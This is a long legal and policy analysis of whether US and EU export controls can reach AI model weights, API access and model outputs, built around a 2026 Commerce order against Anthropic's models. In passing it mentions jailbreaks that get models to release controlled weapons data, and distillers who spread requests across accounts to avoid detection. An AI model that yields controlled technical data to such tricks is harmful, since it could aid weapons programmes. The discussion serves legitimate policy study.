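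He calls weights the "cleanest fit", since they are the technology itself and a company that sends a weights file to a foreign customer has plainly transferred it. But Anthropic kept its weights on its own servers, so a control on them would not have affected ordinary users. It would mainly have affected the company's own employees who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, some of whom might have been able to fix the jailbreak. Over time, he warns, such a rule would make it hard for American laboratories to hire the foreign researchers they depend on.

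The status of model outputs is less certain. If a model wrote instructions for building controlled hacking software, those instructions would arguably count as technology, just as they would if a person had written them.

He is most doubtful about access. American export controls have not traditionally applied when foreigners use software that stays on a US company's servers. He says this is why the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which would extend the controls to remote access by foreigners. Without such a law, Commerce would have to defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution, by arguing that it had to block everything if Anthropic's filters could not stop dangerous outputs from reaching foreigners. The two sides disputed whether the filters were that weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* draws a similar line, treating an employee's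 direct access to weights as probably a release of technology and a customer's prompt as probably not.

Rozenshtein concludes that Congress has to set standards and a process if the US government wants to switch frontier models on and off. Anthropic's chief executive had called for a similar approach in an essay a few days before the letter arrived, with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism.

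Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI reaches a similar limit by considering what a model is for. The catch-alls already apply, without a new law, to an unlisted model destined for a use they prohibit. The difficulty is telling which models are destined for such a use, and here he sees a difference between models built for a narrow task and general-purpose models.

Developers who build a model for a narrow job leave evidence of its purpose. To train a system that recognises armoured vehicles, somebody has to collect and label pictures of them. Brockmann points out that many arms producers prepare their own training data or commission a private data set, which makes it easier to show that the model was meant for a weapon. An exporter can apply the ordinary legal tests to a model like that, such as whether it is software "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item.

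A general-purpose model may end up in a targeting system, but its developer trained it on a vast range of text and sells the same product to everybody. Brockmann doesn't think governments can cover all transfers of widely applicable models without "serious disruption to AI development and commercial trade". He also thinks some companies and researchers may not realise that the controls apply to the models they share.

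His other worry concerns the list of forbidden uses. Treaties on weapons of mass destruction set out what governments should stop, but there is much less guidance for military AI. States have talked for years about autonomous weapons, AI that selects targets and AI that advises commanders, but they have not agreed which of these are dangerous enough to justify special restrictions. This is a particular problem for a control based entirely on end use, because a company can't ask its customer the right question if its government has not decided which uses to restrict.

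Most of his remedies would give exporters clearer criteria to check. Governments could announce which uses of AI trigger the controls, perhaps starting with fully autonomous weapons, and publish guidance on when a model meets the existing legal definitions. They could add particular sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, to the Wassenaar Arrangement's list or the EU's. He would also widen the military end-use controls to cover more high-risk destinations and users, including those who might use AI in serious human rights abuses. Britain's Article 12A, which covers police and security services in embargoed countries, already does some of this.

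The Law Reform Institute made a related argument about outputs in *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, published in Just Security before the June order. The institute argues that existing law clearly covers some of what models write, and that the company running a closed model is probably the exporter. Because civil liability is strict, the company may still be liable when a user tricks the model. But regulators designed the rules for "discrete transfers of static information between known parties", and a chatbot serves a huge number of strangers.

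According to the institute, a developer cannot check each answer against the control lists in real time, because the result depends on the user's nationality and location, and on whether the information is already public. If the developer blocks every subject the lists touch, from aerospace to advanced manufacturing, the model loses much of its value for research and teaching. If it does neither, it may break the law. The institute therefore wants agencies to issue guidance that is strict for the most sensitive technologies and looser elsewhere, and that accounts for what foreign models can already do.

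The institute is less worried than Rozenshtein about foreign employees. Universities, national laboratories and defence contractors have long used technology control plans, which combine staff screening, access limits and records of who used what. The institute thinks AI companies could adapt these plans without shutting out foreign researchers.

Published weights are the hardest case for anyone who wants to keep part of the system. In the Lawfare article *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Joe Khawam accepts that developers lose control once the weights are out. He thinks export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". End-use controls apply to transfers, so the obvious time to apply one is before the developer publishes. After that, officials have to find something scarcer than the file to control. For example, the rule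 that ended the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, but does not restrict the models.

### They are the wrong instrument

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that export controls "can only function where physical chokepoints exist." Officials enforce controls on ordinary goods by tracking serial numbers, assessing the buildings where customers store the items, and visiting to check that the goods are where they should be. The institute says a model offered as a cloud service has no such chokepoints. A customer can open an account with an email address, without being asked for a nationality, and can hide their location with a cheap virtual private network. The June order would not have stopped an American from asking the model a question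 and forwarding the answer to a foreigner.

R Street also rejects the comparison with banks, which must verify their customers by law, because AI companies have no such duty. It doubts that any existing mechanism could have done what the order required. Its argument is about hosted models, but the premise would apply to private transfers of weights too. A private transfer at least has a named recipient, but the weights have no serial number, and an inspector who found the file on the right computer would learn nothing about other copies.

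The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that favours light regulation, objects that Washington has been trying to lock AI away like uranium. Its paper *You Can't Export-Control the Future* argues that AI behaves more like malware, which is hard to contain and easy to adapt. The center would focus on the places where people use models, through cloud services, identity checks, monitoring and security controls, an approach closer to fraud prevention than to the control of nuclear materials.

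In a follow-up, *Open Models, Closed Minds*, the center's Kristian Stout urged policymakers to keep a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools spread widely, and to abandon export controls that fail to achieve their purpose. This position leaves room for some government involvement. The promises that ended the June order covered testing, better safeguards and reports of malicious activity, which are closer to what the center recommends than to a licensing system.

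The value of a control also depends on what it would deny anybody. Anthropic had said that weaker models, one of them Chinese, could find the same vulnerabilities. R Street made the same point about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and asked why Commerce had not restricted that model too. This is Hoefer's incremental-risk approach, and it leads to few controls. If a Chinese developer has already published a model with similar abilities, a licence requirement on American weights costs American companies sales and takes nothing away from a determined adversary.

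Alvin Wang Graylin of Stanford and Jon Rosenwasser, a former budget director for the US intelligence community, think the controls do further damage because users who lose access look elsewhere. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), they grant that a model like Mythos could give a hostile actor a real advantage against banks and infrastructure if its safeguards failed. But they think denying access has worked poorly so far, and write that the gap with China had narrowed after three years of American controls on chips. On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026.

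They read the reaction to the June order the same way. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised access without borders. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser argue more broadly that hundreds of millions of people had come to depend on a service, and Washington showed every foreign government and company that the service could vanish overnight. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute similarly said customers would now worry that the government might cut off their access to American models, and would expect the same to happen with OpenAI and Google.

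William Reinsch, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict American controls have encouraged foreigners to build or buy alternatives. His examples include night-vision equipment, communications satellites, encryption and semiconductors. Overly strict controls also cut off the sales that pay for the next generation of products.

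But Reinsch doesn't think selling freely is safe either. He expects American products sold around the world to end up in China and Russia through carelessness or crime, and he thinks such leaks matter far more now that the United States has a capable rival. He doesn't trust technical safeguards to last, so he advises running faster than the competition, which he admits is a depressing conclusion for a column about export control. His evidence supports R Street's view of the harm strict controls do, but offers little support for the view that removing them would be harmless.

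The last complaint is about how the government used the power. R Street objected that Commerce had acted without notice or published criteria, and that any later administration could do the same to a company it disliked. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that fought the American restrictions on encryption, called export controls "uniquely susceptible to abuse" but accepted that real cybersecurity risks might justify limited rules. In June, the four members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick asked what "principled distinctions" the department was drawing between models and whether it planned to send similar notices to other developers.

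The letter would not have helped another company avoid the same treatment. Lutnick cited military intelligence and did not mention cybersecurity, as Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* pointed out, so a rival reading it could not have learned which ability to guard more carefully. Hoefer worries that a series of private decisions starts to work like a rule before anyone has written one. Unlike the other objections, this one has a fairly simple remedy, since the government could publish its criteria at any time, though doing so would not make a weights file any easier to trace.

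### What each view depends on

Much of the disagreement comes down to a handful of premises about law and fact.

| Premise | The existing powers are enough | They can govern some transfers | They are the wrong instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Law:** do the rules cover weights? | Yes; they have long covered intangible software and technology | Yes, more clearly than anything else about a model | Perhaps, but the rules assume goods that inspectors can trace |
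| **Law:** is API access an export? | Yes, or officials may restrict it as a precaution | Doubtful without a new statute, though some outputs may be exports | Treating it as one stretches the law too far |
| **Law:** how precisely must the government define the prohibited use? | A risk of diversion is enough, even for a worldwide requirement | Governments must first say which uses of AI they want to stop | It must publish criteria and apply them to every developer |
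| **Fact:** can anyone identify the user and the use? | Officials can, well enough to act on the risk | Yes for a named recipient or a purpose-built model; rarely otherwise | No; users can hide, and files can be copied |
| **Fact:** can an adversary get the same ability elsewhere? | Not a reason to wait, because spread is irreversible | Relevant to which transfers deserve a control | Yes, from rival American models and Chinese open ones |
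| **Fact:** what can controls do after publication? | Little, so officials must act first | Something, at chokepoints other than the weights | Little; spreading defensive tools works better |
| **Fact:** what do strict controls cost? | Less than a dangerous ability spreading; officials can lift them quickly | Too much if they cover every general-purpose model | Lost sales, lost trust and stronger foreign competitors |

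## Whether the legal tests fit a general-purpose model

Before sending a weights file abroad, a developer has to determine whether export law covers the file, what the customer wants it for, how much the developer knows about that purpose, and which country the customer is in. The last three questions are harder than the first because legislators had in mind products with a fixed purpose, whereas a general-purpose model's purpose depends on who is using it.

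### Software or technology

Export law divides intangible items into software and technology, and weights fit awkwardly into both. BIS's *Part 772*, the definitions section of the American regulations, defines software as a collection of one or more "programs". A weights file contains no instructions, only numbers that a fairly short program multiplies by. Technology is information necessary for developing, producing, using or repairing an item. A blueprint counts because an engineer can use it to make a pump, but it is hard to name a separate item that weights describe. A computer uses weights directly to perform tasks, and nobody reads them to learn how to make something.

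A lawyer could get around this by treating the weights as part of the software, much as the rate tables in a tax program are part of the program. Or the weights could be technology for operating an AI system, which can't run without them. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among some forty countries that supplies much of the EU's control list, includes "models, formulae, tables" among the forms of technical data. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI thinks this could conceivably extend to trained models, which would support the technology reading. The drafters were probably thinking of engineering models, but the wording doesn't exclude trained ones.

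The US government classified model weights as technology once, in the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule put them under 4E091 on the Commerce Control List, where the letter E stands for technology and D for software. In August 2026, BIS's definitions still referred readers looking up "model weights" to that entry. Now that the rule has been rescinded, exporters again rely on the general definitions.

Whether weights count as software or technology matters little for a catch-all. Any capable chatbot is a dual-use item under EU law either way, and the American rules on weapons of mass destruction cover any item subject to the EAR. The classification matters more for a laboratory's own staff. Giving a foreign engineer in California access to weights is a deemed export if they are technology, but arguably not if they are more like object code, which the deemed export rule excludes.

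The choice also affects whether a control list could cover a model without naming it. Lists extend to software "specially designed or modified" for a listed item, and to technology "required" for that item to reach its controlled performance. Brockmann thinks basic machine-learning algorithms would mostly fail the "required" test because they have so many other applications, and the same goes for general-purpose weights. BIS expressly excludes software from "specially designed" if the developer made it as a general-purpose product, with no knowledge that it was for a particular product or type of product. The developer must prove this with documents from the time, such as design papers, marketing plans or contracts. A company that advertises one model for programming, tutoring and legal research will have many such documents.

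Cremean found that the existing American list controls on AI software covered only niche, closed-weight systems. The catch-alls are therefore the main rules that could apply to a general-purpose model.

### What the exporter has to know

Every developer of a powerful model knows that somebody could misuse it. Several publish reports on how much their models help with hacking or biology. If that sort of knowledge triggered a catch-all, developers would need a licence for every foreign customer.

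The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) interpret "aware" as "positive knowledge of the intended misuse", so the mere possibility of misuse is not enough. The exporter has to assess the particular case, and a theoretical risk with no basis in its facts doesn't count. The guidelines are about surveillance products, but they treat awareness as the same concept that Article 4 uses for weapons. They do not bind exporters, as Hughes Hubbard's *EU Commission Publishes New Guidelines on Scope of Catch-All Controls* points out, and a court could take a different view.

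An exporter can't avoid awareness by asking no questions, because the guidelines require it to gather enough information to assess the risk. It is less clear how much the exporter must do. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a trade association for technology companies, asked the Commission for examples of documents to check and reasonable steps to take. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI noted that businesses had also asked for practical examples and case studies, and that the final guidelines included none.

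The American standard is stricter. "Knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and BIS infers that awareness when a person consciously disregards or wilfully avoids the facts. But the knowledge must still concern a particular export. Under BIS's military end-use rule, for example, the exporter must know at the time of the export that the item is for a military end use or user.

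Under this test, a developer with many customers could be almost certain that its exports will end up helping a weapons programme and still not need a licence for any of them. Suppose it supplies weights to 5,000 foreign companies, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of passing the file to a weapons programme. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^5000, or more than 99 per cent, but the chance for any single customer is 0.1 per cent, which is not a high probability.

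The same is true of a company that sells valves, but a weapons programme that diverts one valve gets only that valve, whereas a programme that obtains one copy of the weights can make as many more as it wants. The exporter applies the test to each customer separately, but the harm from weights depends on whether any customer lets them leak.

A government notice avoids this problem because BIS can act on an "unacceptable risk" and can consider all the customers together. Lutnick did roughly that in June, when he required a licence for every foreign user because some of them might be working for military intelligence. His power covers "specific exports", and no court has decided whether that phrase can include exports to every foreign user.

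In addition to the triggers of exporter awareness and government notice, Article 4(3) lets each member state adopt a lower threshold, the exporter's suspicion. The European Commission's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (May 2026) lists fifteen states that have done so, including Italy, Sweden, Ireland and Austria, along with two of Belgium's three regions. The other eleven states, including Germany, France, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland, have not. For surveillance products under Article 5, only nine states and part of Belgium have adopted the suspicion test.

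The same transfer can therefore need a licence in Sweden but not in France. The lower threshold might have mattered in France, which is home to Mistral, the EU's best-known developer of large models. The exporter of an electronic file is whoever decides to transmit it, so a company with offices in both countries might be able to choose which rule applies by choosing where to make that decision.

The suspicion standard is also hard to apply to weights. The exporter needs grounds to suspect something about a particular sale, and an evaluation showing that a model can help design a pathogen is only evidence about the model. The British warning signs for weapons-related exports include a customer who turns down routine installation and training. But many legitimate customers, such as hospitals with confidential records, want to run a model on their own machines, disconnected from the internet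 and without the vendor's help. A weapons laboratory would want the same arrangement. The AI Diffusion Rule came with warning signs about model weights, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, but the US government has since abandoned the rule.

### The prohibited uses

Of the three end uses that Article 4 of the European Union's regulation restricts, the one concerning weapons of mass destruction is broad enough to cover any model. It applies to use "in connection with" developing, producing, handling, operating, maintaining, storing, detecting, identifying or disseminating chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and the item doesn't have to be important to the work. If a developer knew that a nerve-agent plant wanted to use its model to keep purchasing records, the developer would probably have to report the sale. The wording may be too broad,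 since civil defence laboratories also detect and identify chemical weapons.

The military use is much narrower, and its three activities come from the world of factories:

- Building an item into listed military equipment fits weights reasonably well, for example if a customer installs them in a drone's targeting computer.
- Using "production, test or analytical equipment" to develop, make or maintain military items fits badly. Engineers might use a model to design a missile part, but a file of numbers is not obviously equipment, and control lists put equipment and software in separate groups.
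- Using unfinished products in an arms plant doesn't fit at all.

Much of what an army would want from a general-purpose model falls outside all three. It could use the model to translate captured documents, plan supply convoys, summarise intelligence reports or draft orders without building it into a weapon or using it as factory equipment. An EU authority can't bring these uses under control by sending a notice, because a notice under Article 4 has to concern one of the same prohibited uses.

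The military end-use control applies only where there is an arms embargo. The regulation counts only embargoes imposed by a decision or common position of the Council of the EU, a decision of the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding UN Security Council resolution. The EU's embargo on China rests instead on a declaration by its heads of government in June 1989. On a literal reading, Article 4 may therefore not cover Chinese military customers, though a member state could take a broader view.

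The remaining use Article 4 covers is as parts for military equipment that left a member state illegally. This would rarely involve a model, because somebody would have to supply weights for, say, a drone smuggled out of the EU.

The EU rule covers every unlisted item but few military uses. The American military rule covers many military uses, including the work of engineers designing a missile part and any sale to the armed forces. But for China and the four countries treated like it, the rule covers few items, because an exporter's knowledge matters only if the item is in the supplement, which names items by their control-list classification. Weights that are on no list have no such classification.

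The military-intelligence rule has no such supplement, so an American developer that knows its customer is a Chinese military-intelligence unit needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR, including unlisted weights. This rule fits a general-purpose model more clearly than any other American catch-all, which helps explain why Lutnick chose it in June. However, the developer may not know who its customer is, because a military-intelligence unit is among the customers least likely to identify themselves.

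### Surveillance and the "specially designed" test

Unlike Article 4, Article 5 has a test for the item as well as its use. The item must be "specially designed" for the covert surveillance of people, by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems.

Under the guidelines, covert surveillance must have been the "main purpose of the development and design of the product", though the product may have other uses. Goods for billing, marketing or network security don't meet this test, even if someone could spy with them.

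A general-purpose model could do much of a secret police force's reading by translating intercepted emails, summarising them and picking out people who seem to be organising a protest. Analysing the messages would meet Article 5's activity requirement, since any one of the four activities is enough. But the model wasn't built mainly for surveillance, so it isn't a cyber-surveillance item, however well it performs these tasks.

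Even if a developer learned that a police force wanted its general-purpose weights for reading dissidents' mail, Article 5 would not require it to tell anyone, because the reporting duty applies only to cyber-surveillance items. Government notices under Article 5 are also limited to those items. A member state that wanted to stop the sale would have to use another power, such as the power to add the model to a national control list. DIGITALEUROPE had asked for an explicit exclusion of general-purpose laptops and servers. The main-purpose test gives general-purpose models much the same protection, though it does not mention them.

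According to the guidelines, cameras that film the public are not cyber-surveillance items, but a system that combines them with AI could be. A company that connects cameras, intercepted data and a language model and sells the result to the police may therefore need a licence, while the developer that supplied the model does not. Exporters are also supposed to consider whether their product could become part of such a system. Bromley and Maletta think the control could apply to a component, but only if it was itself specially designed for covert surveillance.

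Fine-tuning can change the answer, because the guidelines refer to "the product" and the customer is buying the tuned version, even though a vendor might argue that surveillance was never the main purpose of its development because nearly all the computation usually went into the general-purpose original. Similarly, under American law's definition of technology, modifying the design of an existing item creates a new one.

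Fine-tuning also leaves the kind of evidence that Brockmann looks for in models built for a narrow task. If a vendor gathered intercepted chats, paid analysts to label them by political content and trained a model to rank the senders, its records would show what the product is for. Advertising it for covert surveillance is one of the warning signs in the guidelines. A model tuned to sort complaints sent to an airline also analyses people's messages, but the passengers expect the airline to read them.

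Facial and emotion recognition are harder to classify. The guidelines do not automatically treat them as cyber-surveillance, because they have other uses, such as checking identity. Tools that can monitor or analyse stored video could qualify, but the exporter must still examine whether covert surveillance was the main purpose. Bromley and Maletta point out that many of the most worrying uses rely on cameras in plain view, and find it hard to see how such uses could count as covert.

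Under the guidelines, surveillance in a public place can be covert if somebody diverts the data to a purpose that the people filmed don't know about. A passenger who sees a camera in a railway station probably expects a guard to be watching, but does not expect software to record her mood or match her face to footage of last month's demonstration. A model trained to find protesters in stored footage would have a fair chance of meeting this test, while one that unlocks telephones would not.

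### Chips used to train models

BIS has applied its catch-alls to AI most directly in a document about chips. On 13 May 2025 it issued BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which warns that advanced chips used to train AI models could enable weapons of mass destruction or military-intelligence uses in China and other countries under an American arms embargo. Three activities may need a licence:

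- exporting the chips to a foreign cloud provider that will use them to train models for a company with its headquarters in one of those countries;
- transferring chips that are already abroad to somebody who will do the same;
- any support by a US person that may assist such training.

In each case BIS looks two steps past the export, to a model trained on the chip and then to that model's use in a weapons programme or by an intelligence service. If that connection is close enough to trigger a catch-all for the chip, sending such a customer the finished weights must trigger one too. BIS did not say so, because its statement concerns chips and services, but it would be odd to control the tools for making a model more strictly than the model itself.

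It is less clear what the exporter has to know. The introduction to the list refers to knowledge that the model will be used for weapons or military intelligence, while the items on the list refer only to knowledge that the training is for a company based in an embargoed country. Read together, they require both. But the second fact is much easier to establish, and a nervous exporter might treat it as sufficient. BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that "could support" these uses, which almost any capable general-purpose model could, even if nobody had broken a rule.

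Lawyers expected the statement to make BIS's demands stricter. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* interpreted training "for or on behalf of" a Chinese company as also covering indirect arrangements. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that the guidance BIS issued that month was not regulation, but argued that it set new standards for what companies should know and check.

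BIS's November 2026 rule on chips for overseas data centres relies on where a cloud provider's customer has its headquarters, which a chip seller can find out. The seller has little hope of finding out what that customer's model will be doing in two years.

### Three transfers

The tests are easier to compare when applied to actual sales. In each case below, a developer sends an unpublished weights file to a named customer, and the base model is not on any control list.

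In the first sale, a hospital group in Brazil buys general-purpose weights to summarise patient records on its own servers. No catch-all applies in the EU, even in a state with the suspicion test, because the customer has a plausible medical use and no link to weapons or repression. The result is the same in the US. Developers in both places know that an employee could copy and sell the file, but that risk is only theoretical. BIS could still require a licence by notice if it saw an unacceptable risk of diversion, as it did for Anthropic's foreign customers in June. If the hospital belonged to the Russian army, an American developer would need a licence, because the American rule covers the armed forces whatever they want the item for. EU Article 4 would not apply, since patient records have nothing to do with making or maintaining weapons, though separate EU sanctions on Russia might.

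In the second sale, the same weights go to a defence contractor in Myanmar, which is under an EU arms embargo. If the contractor says it will install the model in a military drone, an EU developer must report this to its national authority. If the contractor wants the model for its design office, the developer can argue that software is not "production, test or analytical equipment". If the contractor says only that it wants an office assistant, a developer in France has no positive knowledge of a prohibited use, though its government could send a notice if it had better information. A developer in Sweden might need a licence if it had grounds for suspecting that the weights would end up in the drones, but suspecting that the contractor would use them to write tenders would not be enough.

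An American developer could easily identify the Myanmar contractor as a military end user, because the definition includes any company whose work is intended to support military end uses. But the military rule would not require a licence on that basis, because unlisted weights are not in the supplement. The developer would still have to check the Entity List and Treasury sanctions, and BIS could send a notice. If the contractor made chemical weapons, the separate rule on those would apply to any item. The developer would not need this analysis for a contractor in Russia, where the military rule is not limited to items in a supplement.

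In the third sale, a vendor fine-tunes the model to analyse intercepted messages and sells it to the interior ministry of a country under no embargo. An EU vendor should first check whether the product is already a listed item. *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5* (Helder, Klaui and colleagues, 2024) describes a list entry for software that police use to analyse communications obtained from a telecoms company. The entry covers tools that search by identifiers such as a telephone number and then map a person's contacts or movements. If the model does this, the vendor needs a licence whoever the buyer is.

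A model that reads messages and flags the ones about strikes may fall outside that entry, but it probably passes the main-purpose test in Article 5. Police forces intercept messages to find kidnappers, and the guidelines accept that surveillance products have lawful uses. To assess how the ministry will use the model, the vendor has to look at the ministry's record and at any findings by the United Nations, the EU or the Council of Europe. A bad record does not amount to positive knowledge that the ministry will misuse this product, so a German vendor with nothing more might decide that it had no duty to report, although reporting would be prudent. A Danish vendor would probably need a licence, because Denmark has adopted the suspicion test for surveillance items.

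An American vendor making the same sale would have much less to check. Helder and colleagues note that this is one of the few areas where the EU controls something the United States does not. As of November 2024 the US had no catch-all specific to human rights, although BIS had proposed controls on foreign security services that July. The American military rule counts national police as military end users in only seven countries, and it covers every item only for Belarus and Russia.

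The EU result depends on the vendor doing the fine-tuning. If the ministry buys the general-purpose weights and its own engineers tune them on its intercepts, nobody has exported a specially designed product. The vendor's advice on how to do it would probably be uncontrolled too, because the EU's technical assistance rules apply to listed items. The vendor could also sell the tuning separately as an adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts the original model, and only the adapter would have a surveillance purpose. If the model is capable enough, the ministry may not need to train anything and could instead write a page of plain-language instructions describing the messages it wants to find.

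## Whether access through an API is an export

Unlike the Brazilian hospital, the Myanmar contractor and the interior ministry, most foreign users of the leading American models never receive the weights. They send prompts to the provider's servers and get answers back, so a catch-all control applies to them only if that exchange is an export or another rule covers the service. The Commerce Department treated it as an export in its June order against Anthropic, although BIS had been telling companies since 2009 that comparable cloud services were not exports.

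### The American definitions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export to include an "actual shipment or transmission" of an item out of the United States, in any manner. It also includes the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a deemed export.

Serving a user in Toronto through an API counts as an export if the provider transmits an item, meaning goods, software or technology, to Canada. The provider transmits text, and the model stays on its servers. Serving a Canadian user in Chicago sends nothing abroad, so it counts as an export only if the provider releases technology to that user.

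The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.15 Release* (2016) defines a release as a foreign person's inspection of an item that reveals technology or source code, or a spoken or written exchange of technology or source code with a foreign person. A user who asks a model to summarise a contract learns nothing about the model's weights, architecture or code.

BIS explained what "reveals" means when it rewrote these definitions in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). A foreigner who sees a machine briefly has not necessarily received the technology for making it. "Theoretical or potential access" is not a release, because a release happens only when the person actually sees the technology. The State Department, which licenses arms exports, adopted the same position that year and dropped its policy of treating potential access as an export, according to the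 law firm Steptoe's summary, *Inside DDTC's New Definitions of Export, Re-export, Retransfer*.

In the same 2016 rule, BIS made the person who uses a password to obtain technology responsible for its release, rather than the company that stored it. If a foreign spy logs into a laboratory's storage and copies its weights, the spy has made the illegal export. The laboratory would share responsibility only if it had, for example, conspired with the spy or handed over the password knowing how the spy would use it. An API key is also a kind of password, but it gives the customer the model's answers without giving access to the weights.

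### The cloud opinions

In October 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether renting out computing power over the internet was an export. BIS (2009) replied that the regulations did not cover the service, because the provider sent no goods, software or technology to the user. The provider did not have to ask customers their nationality. The rules would apply, however, if the provider also sent customers technology, such as unpublished technical manuals, or knew that the service would directly assist certain weapons programmes.

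BIS also considered who exports the results of a foreign customer's computation. Under the EAR, an exporter is someone in the United States with the authority to decide on and control the sending of an item. BIS reasoned that the user gets the main benefit of the results but cannot be the exporter while abroad, and that the provider is not the exporter either. The results could therefore leave the country without anyone having exported them under the EAR.

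BIS extended this reasoning to the provider's staff in 2011. A cloud company does not need deemed export licences for the foreign administrators who look after its systems, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013) explains.

The third opinion covers the case most like an AI model behind an API. A company described an online shop whose customers would use an application on the seller's server without downloading it. Some customers would be foreign government agencies, and some of the software would be encryption products that the seller could not normally send them without a licence. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) found no export of software, because the user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. It therefore saw "no basis for a license requirement", even for foreign governments using listed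 software. DeButts (2014), a lawyer writing soon afterwards, thought the three opinions together gave software companies a complete account of how to serve foreign customers legally from American servers.

The opinions have limits. BIS wrote each one for a particular company, and warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. That company's customers ran their own programs on their own data, and the company couldn't see what they were doing. An AI provider supplies the program, can read the prompts, and runs the model that composes the answer. BIS also added in 2014 that "there may be export of technology in this context". A customer who uses a program on a server does not receive the program, but the text that comes back could contain controlled technology.

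BIS never withdrew the opinions, which remained on its website under *Advisory Opinions*. In January, Crowell & Moring still wrote in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) that BIS did not consider cloud services exports. Mayer Brown said the June order was novel in treating API access as a release, and warned that any company selling AI products through the cloud could face the same treatment if BIS extended the reasoning. The firm's lawyers also suggested a narrower reading, in which BIS was concerned only with what these two models could do for hackers.

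Mayer Brown found further support in a bill then before Congress that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS lacks that power now. This argument is weaker than the opinions, since legislators sometimes write a bill to remove a doubt. The bill's Senate sponsors said only that the 2018 act "does not explicitly address" remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

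### Distillation

The Commerce Department has not published a legal defence of its position. Harvard Law Review predicted that it would rely on distillation, in which a foreign laboratory trains its own model on another model's answers. The laboratory then has weights with some of the original model's abilities, which is what a control on weights is meant to prevent. The argument is that if access predictably leads to this result, the law should treat access as a transfer. Anthropic cannot easily dismiss the danger, because it has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted its models' abilities in this way.

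Harvard Law Review compares API access to object code, which the deemed export rule excludes even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. If the possibility of laborious extraction does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make API access one. An API user also has less to work with than someone who holds object code, who at least has a copy of the program.

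The comparison is weaker for users abroad. BIS excludes object code only from the deemed export rule, so sending a program to Toronto is still an export of software. Reverse engineering is also slow and inefficient, whereas distillation works well enough that developers complain about it.

A better reason to reject the argument is that a release depends on what the exchange reveals, and the answers do not reveal the weights. A million answers of a thousand words each come to about 6 gigabytes of text, while a model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes. The distiller uses that text to train new weights that imitate the original model's answers, without recovering the original weights.

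Commerce could argue instead that the answers are technology because they are information for developing the distiller's model. It would then have to show that they were necessary for that development, although the distiller could have used another company's model. Even if it succeeded, the export would be the mass collection of answers, which would not include a Canadian hospital's questions about billing software. That reading might justify a notice about bulk collection by a named laboratory. A provider could try to detect such collection in its own traffic, but a careful distiller would spread its requests over many accounts.

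### Answers as controlled technology

The qualification in the 2014 opinion matters more for a language model than for an online shop, because a language model can write engineering instructions. Rozenshtein's theory is that such instructions may be technology. This avoids the difficulty of showing a release, because the provider has clearly sent the answer to the user.

The Law Reform Institute tested whether models produce technical data controlled under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on arms exports, and reported the results in Just Security. The institute and an expert who had helped the State Department decide which items count as military under ITAR put plain questions to publicly available models from four leading American developers. The questions covered several categories of weapon and military equipment on the US Munitions List, and the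 testers did not try to get around the models' safeguards. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably count as controlled technical data.

The institute presented this as a proof of concept. It did not measure how often the models gave such answers, and nobody built anything to check whether the instructions worked. It kept the categories secret to avoid helping anyone evade the rules, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test. The finding rests largely on expert judgement about a legal category. But a user who tried jailbreaks would probably have obtained more, and the institute expects models to give more of this information, and more accurately, as they improve.

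Many answers are not controlled because they repeat what is already public. The institute gives three reasons why this exclusion won't cover every answer. A model can combine scattered public facts into guidance that appears in no published source. The arms rules (ITAR) recognise only certain channels of publication, such as bookshops and libraries, so information that is public under the EAR can still be controlled under the ITAR. And a reply to one user is not a publication, even if anybody could have asked the same question.

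The institute concludes that if a model's answer is an export, the exporter is the company that provides the service, at least when that company also developed the model. The company decides who may use the model and which safeguards to install, so it has the authority to "determine and control" the export. The institute considers the foreign user a poor candidate, because the user is the recipient whose access creates the need for a licence.

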